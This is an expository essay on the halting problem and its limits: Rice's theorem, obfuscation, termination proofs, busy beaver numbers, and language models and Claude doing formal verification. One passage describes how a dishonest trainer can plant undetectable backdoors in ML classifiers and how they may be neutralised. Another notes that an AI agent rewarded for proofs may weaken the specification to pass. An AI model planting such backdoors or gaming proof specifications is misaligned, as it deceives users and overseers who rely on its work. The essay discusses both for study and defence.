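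A tester can use the checker without seeing the program's code. She runs the program on more and more inputs and keeps writing small programs that return the answers found so far and loop forever on every other input. She gives each one to the checker. If the original program has the property, the checker eventually accepts one of them.

But the theorem is about checkers that must say yes to *every* program with the property. The main reason to want the code is that reading it can prove things that no amount of testing could establish. For example, if a program's only line is "output 0", anyone who reads it can prove that it outputs 0 for every input.

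### Programs that always answer

The comparison changes a little if every program under test is guaranteed to answer every input. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and independently Tseitin, showed in the 1950s that the code still doesn't help a checker that must always answer yes or no. According to *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014), such a checker can't do better than running the program. But Richard Friedberg found in 1958 that the code can sometimes help a checker that only has to confirm a property.

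One such property is "outputs 0 for every input, or the first input that gives a different output is compressible". A number is compressible if some program less than half as long as the number, both measured in bits, prints it. A tester can never confirm this property for a program that always outputs 0, because the first different output might still come at an incompressible number.

Now suppose that a reader sees that the program is 1,000 bits long, and that it outputs 0 for every input of up to 3,000 bits. If a different output ever comes, it first comes at a number that we can describe as "the first input for which this program doesn't output 0". That description takes little more than 1,000 bits, so the number is compressible. The property therefore holds whether or not a different output ever comes. (If a different output comes earlier, the reader can search for a short program that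 prints that input.)

The reader used only the code's length. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that in many settings, if you already have a full record of a program's behaviour, the code adds only an upper limit on that behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This resembles the limit on the number of states, but it is much less useful. Only finitely many programs have at most 1,000 bits, so for those that always answer, some finite number of inputs is enough to tell all their behaviours apart. But no program can compute how many inputs are enough for each length. If one could, we could decide whether any given program P halts. We would write a program that outputs 1 on input n if P stops within n steps and 0 otherwise, then test it on enough inputs to learn whether it ever outputs 1.

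### When time is limited

All these comparisons allow the tester unlimited time. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues showed in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that with realistic amounts of time, code can reveal much more than testing. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is unreadable. Researchers hoped the rewritten code would reveal only what people could learn efficiently by running it. This would have given a version of Rice's theorem for efficient computation.

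Barak and colleagues constructed programs that no obfuscator can protect. Their construction uses two long random passwords, a and b. Program C outputs b when its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a for a limited number of steps, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only run C and D on inputs of her choice sees only zeros, unless she guesses a password. But anyone who has code for C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1, as long as the scrambling hasn't made C too slow. If C were replaced by a program that always outputs 0, D would output 0. The code therefore reveals which of the two programs it is, even to someone who can't understand it. C and D can be combined into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

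This doesn't contradict the Rice–Shapiro theorem, because a tester with enough time would eventually try a. It also doesn't mean that code always reveals what people want to know. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a company that pays someone else to train a classifier, such as one that decides on loans. A dishonest trainer can build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by altering an application very slightly. In one version, the classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. No efficient tester without the key can find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained classifier, although someone who read the code might notice the signature check.

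In another version, reading the whole model no longer gives a checker an advantage over testing it. The trainer follows a standard training method but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, even with the training data. The proof covers only certain simple kinds of network.

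*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) showed that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In the simplest case, the correct answers are linear, which means that the answer for a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers. To get the answer for an input x, we choose a random r, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger planted in x is unlikely to activate the backdoor. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure and the model is right about most inputs, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the model or decide whether it has a backdoor.

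## Are computers exempt if their memory is finite or they always halt?

The proof that no program solves the halting problem is about machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so people sometimes object that the result doesn't apply to them, and in principle they are right.

A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ different states, because each bit is 0 or 1. Memory here includes everything that affects what the machine does next, including its place in the program. If the machine receives nothing from outside and chance plays no part in its behaviour, its current state determines what it does next. If it is still running after 2ᵇ steps, it has been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same loop for ever. Running it for 2ᵇ steps therefore shows whether it ever halts. For example, a three-bit machine that is still running after eight steps will never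 halt.

### What it costs to wait for a repeat

A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters of ordinary text, has up to 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so that is about 20 billion states per atom. At a billion steps a second, running through them all would take more than 10⁷³ years. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. A machine with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory can have more states than that. Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that, with numbers this large, theorems that rest only on a machine being finite may not mean much.

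The checker also needs more memory than the machine it checks. It has to store the machine's current state, which takes b bits, and either count the steps or keep an earlier state for comparison, which takes about b more. It also needs room for its own program. A computer therefore can't use this method on a machine with as much memory as itself. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) answer the objection about finite memory in a similar way in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which only a still larger one could check, and so on. "Much larger" is an exaggeration for a machine that takes no input, because a little over twice the memory is enough, but the check can take impractically long.

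Other methods can't save much memory either. Suppose a checker was right about every program that runs in b bits, but needed noticeably fewer than b bits itself. Someone could then use it to build the usual contrary program D, which would also run in b bits. The checker would be wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption.

### Deadlines

We can also decide whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps. Often there is a quicker way. A program that counts to a billion takes at least a billion steps, but anyone who reads it can see straight away that it will halt. No predictor can be this quick for every program, though.

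Suppose that F(p, x) predicts whether program p will answer "yes" to x within t steps, where silence counts as "no". Suppose also that F always finishes with a few steps to spare. Then we can write:

```
D(p):
    if F(p, p) = "yes":
        answer "no"
    else:
        answer "yes"
```

D copies its input, runs F, and reverses the answer. This takes only a few more steps than F alone, so D meets the deadline. When D runs on its own text, it gives the opposite of the answer F predicted, so F is wrong. A predictor that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as the programs themselves, or longer.

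This argument goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies it to anyone who has to decide by a deadline, such as a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee in time. He concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. That goes further than the proof, which only shows that a *general* method must sometimes take that much effort. If a friend has ordered the same coffee every morning for ten years, we can predict her next order with almost no effort, however long she spends looking at the menu. The proof is also about the number of steps, not how long they take, so a fast enough computer could, as Lloyd recognises, simulate a brain and reach the decision first.

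### Programs that halt on every input

Some questions become easy if we allow only programs that halt on every input. For example, we can find out whether such a program outputs 0 when the input is 7 by running it on 7 and waiting. For programs in general, that question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Matos (2016) points out in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that programs can compute if the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, so that no loop can run forever.

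Questions about *all* inputs are still a problem. Take any program P and input x, and write:

```
T(n):
    run P on x for n steps
    if P has stopped: output 1
    else: output 0
```

T halts on every input n because it runs P for at most n steps. If P stops after 5,000 steps, T outputs 0 for every n below 5,000 and 1 from then on. If P never stops, T always outputs 0. So a method that could decide whether any always-halting program outputs 0 on every input could also decide the halting problem. The question is undecidable even though T always halts, because T has infinitely many possible inputs.

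Matos worked out how hard many such questions are, and guaranteed halting often helps a little. If two programs that always halt behave differently, we can confirm this by trying one input after another until their outputs differ. For programs in general, no procedure can confirm every case where two programs behave alike, or every case where they differ. But some questions remain just as hard for primitive recursive functions, which always halt. One is whether every whole number is the program's output for some input. No procedure can confirm every case where this is true, or every case where it is false.

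The programs can be even simpler, and just evaluate a polynomial, which takes a few additions and multiplications. For every primitive recursive function, there is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that equals 0 for some whole-number inputs if and only if the function equals 0 for some input. But no procedure can decide, for every such polynomial, whether it equals 0 for any whole-number inputs.

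The difficulty remains even when the programs are fast. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) describes exactly which properties a checker can decide or semi-decide when every program halts. It also covers programs that run in polynomial time.

### Languages in which every program halts

Programmers can guarantee halting by using a language in which it is impossible to write an endless loop. But such a language can't contain its own interpreter, which is a program that takes the text of any program in the language, together with an input, and outputs the result. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give a short proof. Suppose that U is such an interpreter, written in the language itself. Then we could also write this program in the language:

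```
E(p):
    output U(p, p) + 1
```

When E runs on its own text, it outputs one more than U(E, E). But U(E, E) is whatever E outputs on its own text, so E's output would have to be one more than itself. In an ordinary language, E would run forever, so there would be no contradiction. Here every program halts, so U can't be in the language.

People can still write U in another language, and it will always halt because every program it interprets halts. Each of these languages therefore leaves out at least one program that always halts, so no language contains all the programs that always halt and no others.

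Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, constructed an apparent exception, a self-interpreter for F-omega, a language in which every program halts. F-omega's strict rules about types, the kinds of data that each program accepts, exclude programs like E. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, then showed that under their definition practically every language of this kind has a self-interpreter. He admitted that he had abused the definition, and asked for a better one. Ding and Zhang think that a realistic interpreter should accept any text and check the types itself. They show that F-omega can't contain such an interpreter, at least if it comes with a way of joining a program's text to an input. The results don't conflict, because they use different definitions of an interpreter.

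### AI systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose building AI only from machines that are certain to halt and from parts that people have proved to be aligned. Requiring the machines to halt is meant to make the whole system checkable. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text. Since the marker might never come, developers set a maximum length. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, so Melo and colleagues want a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls the longer the system runs, and describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. That seems wrong to me, because a falling reward only gives the system a reason to stop, whereas the counter forces it to.

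They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. The program T is a counterexample, since it always halts, yet no procedure can decide, for every program of its form, whether that program always outputs 0. But their worked example is a neural network whose input is always L bits long, so a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs. A checker also has finitely many cases to try if the counter's limit is the same N steps for every input, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in N steps. The claim therefore holds for machines that halt within a fixed number of steps, but not for all machines that always halt.

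Even when the number of cases is finite, it is usually far too large to check every one. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ pictures. Melo and colleagues accept that checking every case is infeasible, and suggest designing systems so that checking takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. A million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about 38 years. They also accept that a system can be certain to halt without being aligned.

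### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In 2026 Gumbau Mezquita replied that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. His argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". Some sentences are true in an infinite structure but in no finite one. "For every person there is someone taller" is an example, because in any finite group nobody is taller than the tallest person.

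Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in some finite structure. We can semi-decide this by trying all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on. But no procedure can semi-decide whether a sentence is true in *all* finite structures.

The usual proof turns each Turing machine into a sentence. The objects stand for moments in time and squares on the tape, and the relations record which symbol is on which square at each moment, where the machine is and what state it is in. The sentence requires the record to start correctly, follow the machine's rules and end with the machine halting. A finite structure that satisfies the sentence is a record of a halting run, so such a structure exists if and only if the machine halts.

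Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021) give a computer-checked version of the proof in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*. They show that the question is undecidable if sentences can mention even one relation between pairs of objects, such as "is taller than", but decidable if they can mention only properties of single objects, such as being red.

Gumbau Mezquita treats every possible finite computer as a structure and a safety requirement as a sentence, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware. This is correct if the algorithm has to handle every requirement and computers of every size, but it doesn't apply to a single known machine. A computer with a known amount of memory is one finite structure, and, as Gumbau Mezquita grants, a checker can settle any first-order sentence about it by going through its objects. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that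 one particular design is safe at every size.

He also objects that checking even one finite system can take far too long, and compares it to chess, which is finite but too large to search completely. This is a better objection to Melo and colleagues than Trakhtenbrot's theorem, at least where their plan relies on trying every input. They also have a method that avoids this search, in which a program they call a judge examines each output as the system produces it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with one the judge accepts. The last step that keeps the cat program's output between 0 and 1 is a simple example. The method works for any model that halts, whatever its size, provided the judge always answers and is always right.

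## What can still be proved or reasonably believed about a program?

A checker can always answer and always be right about a simple requirement, such as that a number lies between 0 and 1, but not about what programs do in general. Anyone who builds a checker for programs therefore has to give something up. The checker may leave some programs undecided, like a *partial halting tester*, which is right whenever it answers but doesn't always answer. It may sometimes be wrong, like H₁₀₀₀, which answers "runs forever" for any program still running after 1,000 steps. Or it may accept only some programs, such as those written in a language in which every program halts.

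There is no best partial halting tester. Suppose a tester always returns "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown", and its definite answers are always right. We can build D from it as before, so that D loops if the answer is "halts" and stops otherwise. When D runs on its own text, either definite answer would be wrong, so the tester returns "unknown" and D stops. We can add this fact to the tester to get a better one, but the same construction then gives a new D for which the better tester returns "unknown". In practice, people care more about whether a tester can handle the programs they write.

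Linux's eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. An endless loop there could freeze the whole computer, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel runs it. The verifier follows the paths through the program instruction by instruction and tracks the range of values each variable could have. If it can't show that every path ends and that none touches forbidden memory, it rejects the program, even though the program might be safe.

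Until 2019 the verifier rejected almost anything with a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but it rejects a program if checking it means processing more than a million instructions. It may well reject a harmless loop with ten million passes, and eBPF programmers often rewrite safe code until the verifier can follow it. The verifier can also accept unsafe code, because it is a large program and has bugs. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used a mistake in how it tracked ranges to gain full control of a Linux machine.

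### Proving that a loop ends

No one can run a loop on infinitely many inputs, so to prove that it always ends, people usually look for a *ranking function*. This assigns a whole number, zero or more, to each state of the program, and the number gets smaller on every pass through the loop. Since a whole number can't keep falling without going below zero, the loop must end. Turing suggested in 1949 that programmers should supply such a quantity to whoever checks their work.

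In a countdown, the ranking function is the number itself:

```
while n > 0:
    n = n − 1
```

Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides both a and b, needs slightly more thought:

```
while b > 0:
    replace (a, b) with (b, remainder of a ÷ b)
```

Starting from 48 and 18, Euclid's algorithm produces the pairs (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and returns 6. The ranking function is b, the second number in each pair. It shrinks at every step because a remainder is always smaller than the number we divided by, so the algorithm halts for every pair of starting numbers.

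Now compare this loop:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else: n = 3n + 1
```

The number n is not a ranking function for this loop because it can rise, as it does from 7 to 22. From 27 the loop takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 before it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Evans (2026), in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

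If the conjecture is true, the number of passes left is a ranking function for the loop. But proving that this number is finite for every n would mean proving the conjecture. Nobody has found a quantity that they can show to fall without already knowing that the loop ends.

The Collatz conjecture is still open. According to ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, Lech Mazur proved in September 2026 that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, or about 145 steps for numbers near a million. On 1 December, the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that Collatz may be the hardest open conjecture that is easy to explain.

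There are still good reasons to believe the conjecture. Computers have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹. There is also a rough argument that numbers tend to shrink. The loop triples an odd number and adds 1, which gives an even number. If the binary digits behave like coin flips, the loop then halves that number twice on average before reaching the next odd number. One tripling and two halvings multiply the number by about 3/4. However, the digits aren't coin flips, and a single exception would make the conjecture false.

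In 1972 John Conway showed that no procedure can decide, for every loop of this general type, whether a given starting number reaches 1. That doesn't rule out a future proof for Collatz's own loop.

### Programs that search for the proof

Termination provers search for ranking functions automatically. They commonly fix a form, such as c₁x + c₂y + c₃, and use a solver to look for constants that make it work. For a loop that adds 1 to x while x is less than y, the solver finds y − x. If that form fails, the prover can try more complicated ones or look for evidence of an endless run, and it eventually stops without an answer if nothing works. Programmers can also name the quantity that falls, so that the verifier only has to check it. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, they do this with a "decreases clause", which Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists among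 the notes that users often have to write.

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, penalizes a wrong answer much more heavily than an "unknown". A correct "terminates" earns two points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32, enough to cancel sixteen correct ones. A correct "doesn't terminate" earns one point, but only with a valid *witness*, a description of an endless run that a separate program can check. PROTON came first for termination of C programs in the 2026 results, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE (SV-COMP, 2026).

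Another competition includes string rewriting, in which a system keeps replacing one piece of text with another. If the only rule is to replace "ab" with "ba", for example, the process must end, because each replacement leaves one fewer pair in which an a comes before a b. Most of the competition's problems are much harder. Frohn (2026) reported in July that a prover called MnM had found 131 new proofs in the standard category. He also reported many failed certificates (proofs written out for a separate checker) and one faulty termination proof by AProVE. A prover may be sound in theory and still contain bugs, so its proofs should be checked separately.

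Provers can also work on restricted classes of programs. For some classes of systems that involve chance, AProVE can now always determine whether a system halts with probability 1.

### Language models on termination questions

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues gave language models 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025 and asked whether each one halts on all inputs. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON. Both models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

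These scores depended partly on withholding inconsistent answers. The researchers compared ten answers from a model to each question, and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. GPT-4o, an older model, scored −5,145 with a single answer and 546 under this rule. GPT-5 gained much less because its answers disagreed on only about 3% of the programs. The models' scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's mistakes were mostly on programs that do several things at once.

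The models were much better at giving the right answer than at supporting it. When GPT-5 and Claude correctly answered that a program could run forever, only about 41% of their witnesses were valid. The scoring required no evidence for a "terminates" answer. Some of the failures may be due to the complicated witness format. On 40 short programs, the researchers instead asked for the exact condition under which the program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude's first attempt was right 87% of the time on these, and 77% on 40 programs with harder conditions.

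A correct answer without a proof can still be very useful to someone trying to find bugs, since it shows where to look. It is less useful to someone who has to guarantee that a pacemaker's software never gets stuck.

### Proofs for software that people already use

An unreliable prover can give reliable results if something else checks its proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Together, the model and the checker are as sound as the checker alone, though the model may never find a proof.

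Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved, for each of 239 existing tests, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so nobody could try them all. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs.

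The work took a few weeks. Proofs on this scale used to take far too much work. For CompCert, a C compiler that people proved correct, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Claude's are longer still. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the total at a billion. At either length, no person will ever read them, which is acceptable only because the checker verifies them.

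Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, so some of the proofs are about the repaired code. Claude found no proof for some tests, and Anthropic published a precise statement of what remained to be proved.

The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover faulty hardware or parts of the library that the tests never reach. They also provide little assurance that the output is correct. A library that turned every photograph into a blank page without crashing would pass unless the test checked the picture. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model and far more widely used.

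### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, so engineers need only one program that does the job and that they can prove safe. A participant in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* made the same point. If engineers can't prove that a program is safe, they can change it or write another, as Claude did when it fixed bugs before proving that the code was free of them.

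In theory this can fail. For any sound theory whose proofs a program can check, there are functions that programs can compute for every input, but none of the programs for such a function can be proved in the theory to always halt. A language in which every program halts can't contain its own interpreter for the same reason. Still, the known examples come from logic, and people are unlikely to need one in ordinary software such as a banking app.

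A more practical problem is that a proof is only about the *specification*, the exact statement of what the program should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in which someone asks an AI tool to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool wrote a formal version in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so this version has no case in which it could fail. It is therefore true, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way.

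A proof also depends on a model of the machine. Consider this loop:

```
i = 0
while i ≤ n:
    i = i + 1
```

For whole numbers with no upper limit, n + 1 − i is a ranking function, which proves that the loop always ends. But many languages store whole numbers in 32 bits, and in Java, adding 1 to the largest such number, 2,147,483,647, gives the most negative one. If n is 2,147,483,647, i can never exceed n, and the loop runs forever.

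Verified software can also fail because of code the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes random tests that the kirancodes.me writer ran on a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had a proof in the language Lean. The 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code. They did reveal two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code on which all Lean programs depend. This seems to me a good argument for proofs, as long as people remember which code they cover.

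### Halting for almost all programs

Without a proof, we might still ask how likely a program is to halt. In *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (2006), Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that a fast procedure can determine whether a machine halts for almost all Turing machines of a certain kind. Among those with n states, the share it settles approaches 100% as n grows.

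Their machines start at the left end of a tape that extends endlessly only to the right. A machine that moves left from the first square falls off the tape, and its computation breaks off. Suppose we fill in a machine's table of rules at random. Whenever the machine enters a state for the first time, it follows a rule it hasn't used before, which is equally likely to send it left or right. It therefore moves at random until it returns to an earlier state, and a random walk on a line is certain to step to the left of its starting point eventually.

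The procedure runs a machine until it halts, falls off the end of its tape or returns to an earlier state, and gives no answer if a state repeats. A machine with a million states typically takes over a thousand steps to repeat a state, and by then it has probably fallen off. By a rough calculation, the procedure gives no answer for about 8% of machines with 10,000 states and 3% of those with a million.

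The procedure works because nearly all of these machines crash almost at once by running off the end of the tape. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions. Even for the original machines, Alexander Rybalov showed in 2007 that no procedure can make the share of machines it leaves unsettled shrink exponentially fast.

In many programming languages, the unsettled share can't shrink to zero. Suppose a program is a string of bits, and anything after its last instruction is a comment, which the program can read but which otherwise has no effect. For any tester, we can write a program D that reads its whole file, including the comment, runs the tester on it, and does the opposite of what the tester answers. If D is c bits long, one in 2ᶜ strings of any greater length begins with D, and the tester fails on all of them. This share may be tiny, but it stays the same however long the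 programs get.

We can also infer little about the programs people write from results about random programs. Almost no random string of characters is a web browser, so a tester could be right about nearly all strings and still fail on every browser.

### Programs that have already run for a long time

*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), by Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, examines what we can learn from watching a program run. There are at most 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so they can halt at no more than 2ᴺ different steps. For 20-bit programs, that is at most about a million steps. If we pick one of the first billion steps at random, the chance that some 20-bit program halts at that step is at most about one in a thousand.

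The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. If a short program stops after an enormous number of steps, then "the number of steps this program takes" is a short description of that number. Most enormous numbers have no short description, so most of them can't be the number of steps a short program takes before stopping.

Calude and Stay then assume that running times follow a probability distribution that a program can compute. This lets them calculate a time T such that an N-bit program still running at T has only a tiny chance of ever stopping. The result depends heavily on that assumption. No program can compute, for every N, a time by which all the N-bit programs that ever halt have halted, because waiting until then would decide the halting problem. So any cutoff times we compute will be too early for some programs that do halt, and a computable distribution can badly underestimate how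 long those programs run.

Reading the code is often better evidence than waiting, as it was for the program that counts to a billion.

### Betting on whether a program halts

People can believe that a program probably never halts without being able to prove it. Most mathematicians believe this about a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe such beliefs well, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. If a program halts, the basic axioms of arithmetic imply that it does, so its halting should have probability 1 from the start. No computable set of beliefs can meet this requirement for every program.

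In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor replace that standard with one a program can meet. They imagine a market that opens every day and sells shares in mathematical statements. A share in "program p halts" is worth a dollar if p halts and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A separate process gradually proves theorems from a fixed set of axioms. The traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell within a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of days so far).

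A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, counting every outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a method of setting prices that no trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set such prices. Roughly, the program considers more traders each day, gives each a limited budget, and finds prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit however the open questions turn out.

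"Logical Induction" considers an endless list of programs, one for each day, that a fast program can write out. It proves that if every program on the list halts, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth program halts approaches 1, even if that program takes far longer to halt than the inductor could run it. The inductor's probabilities are prices for shares that pay $1 if the program halts, so if the price kept returning to 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at that price and make 40 cents on each share. If the axioms instead prove of each program on the list that it runs forever, the probability of halting approaches 0.

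If all the programs on a list run forever but the axioms don't prove it, the inductor still learns not to expect them to halt soon. For any computable time limit, even one that grows as fast as 2^(2ⁿ), the probability it assigns to the nth program halting within the limit approaches 0 as n grows.

Over time, the inductor's probability that a given program halts approaches 1 if the program halts, and 0 if the axioms prove that it never halts. If the program runs forever but the axioms can't prove this, the probability settles strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if an inductor uses the axioms of a sound theory T, its probability that the D that searches through T's proofs will halt doesn't approach 0, although anyone who accepts that T is sound can prove in a few lines that D runs forever.

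All these guarantees are about the long run. The inductor may be badly wrong about the first million programs on a list, and we can't work out from the theorems when it will start to do better. If it gave the Goldbach program a 2% chance of halting, we couldn't work out how close that was to its eventual estimate either. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is also far too slow to use.

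## How far have people got in deciding which programs halt?

No method settles every program, so one way to measure progress is to go through programs from the smallest up and see where people get stuck. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that does this for Turing machines. Each machine starts on a blank tape, with a 0 in every square, and can write only 0s and 1s. There are finitely many machines with n states, so there is a longest run among those that halt. The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the number of steps in that run.

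This machine holds the record for two states:

```
state A:  on 0, write 1, move right, enter B
          on 1, write 1, move left, enter B
state B:  on 0, write 1, move left, enter A
          on 1, write 1, move right, halt
```

The machine leaves four 1s on the tape and halts at its sixth step, so BB(2) is at least 6. To show that BB(2) is exactly 6, we also have to prove that every two-state machine still running after six steps will run forever, and this kind of proof is usually the hard part of finding a BB value.

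### What a busy beaver number would tell us

Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape. They would run it for at least BB(n) steps, and if it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. The same method covers programs that take input, because we can write the input into the program itself. So a program that could compute BB(n), or any larger number, for every n would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that.

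In fact BB(n) overtakes every computable function and stays ahead. Take a computable function f that never decreases. For each n, we can build a machine that uses n states to write n 1s, then doubles that number, works out f(2n), and counts up to the result before it halts. Everything after the first part takes the same number of states, c, whatever n is. The whole machine has n + c states and runs for more than f(2n) steps, so BB(n + c) is greater than f(2n). Once n is at least c, 2n is at least n + c, so BB(n + c) is also greater than f(n + c). (If f sometimes decreases, we can use its highest value so far instead.)

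### The first five values

A one-state machine halts at its first step or never, so BB(1) = 1. Radó found that BB(2) = 6, and he and his student Shen Lin proved in the 1960s that BB(3) = 21. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later, Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107. His programs couldn't settle every machine, so he went through long printouts of the remaining ones until he was satisfied that none would stop.

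A two-day competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody found a longer run, but Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this one was the longest.

In 2022 Tristan Stérin started bbchallenge, an online project to settle the question. Most of the contributors had no academic position, and some were anonymous. One anonymous contributor, mxdys, put the final proof together in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). bbchallenge gives 2 July 2024 as the date the search ended. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain how the proof works.

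A five-state machine's table has ten entries, and there are 21 ways to fill each, which makes about 16.7 trillion tables. The proof starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. If a machine gets into a loop after using three entries, the other seven don't matter, so one argument covers every table with those three entries. The proof also treats mirror images, and machines that differ only in the names of their states, as the same machine. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever.

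| How the proof settled them | Machines |
|---|---|
| A short run that halted or showed a loop | 175,373,810 |
| A closed set that a program found | 6,011,719 |
| A closed set supplied in advance, which Coq checked | 40 |
| A run of up to 47,176,870 steps that halted | 183 |
| A link to a machine already settled | 24 |
| An individual proof | 13 |

The machines classed as loops include those that repeat the same pattern further and further along the tape. A *closed set* is a collection of situations the machine could be in (each consisting of the tape's contents, the machine's position and its state). It contains the starting situation and, for every situation in it, the next one. The machine therefore never leaves the set, so if the set contains no halting situation, the machine runs forever. For instance, suppose a machine halts only on reading a 0 in state E. If it reads a 1 in every situation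 in the set where it is in state E, it can't halt.

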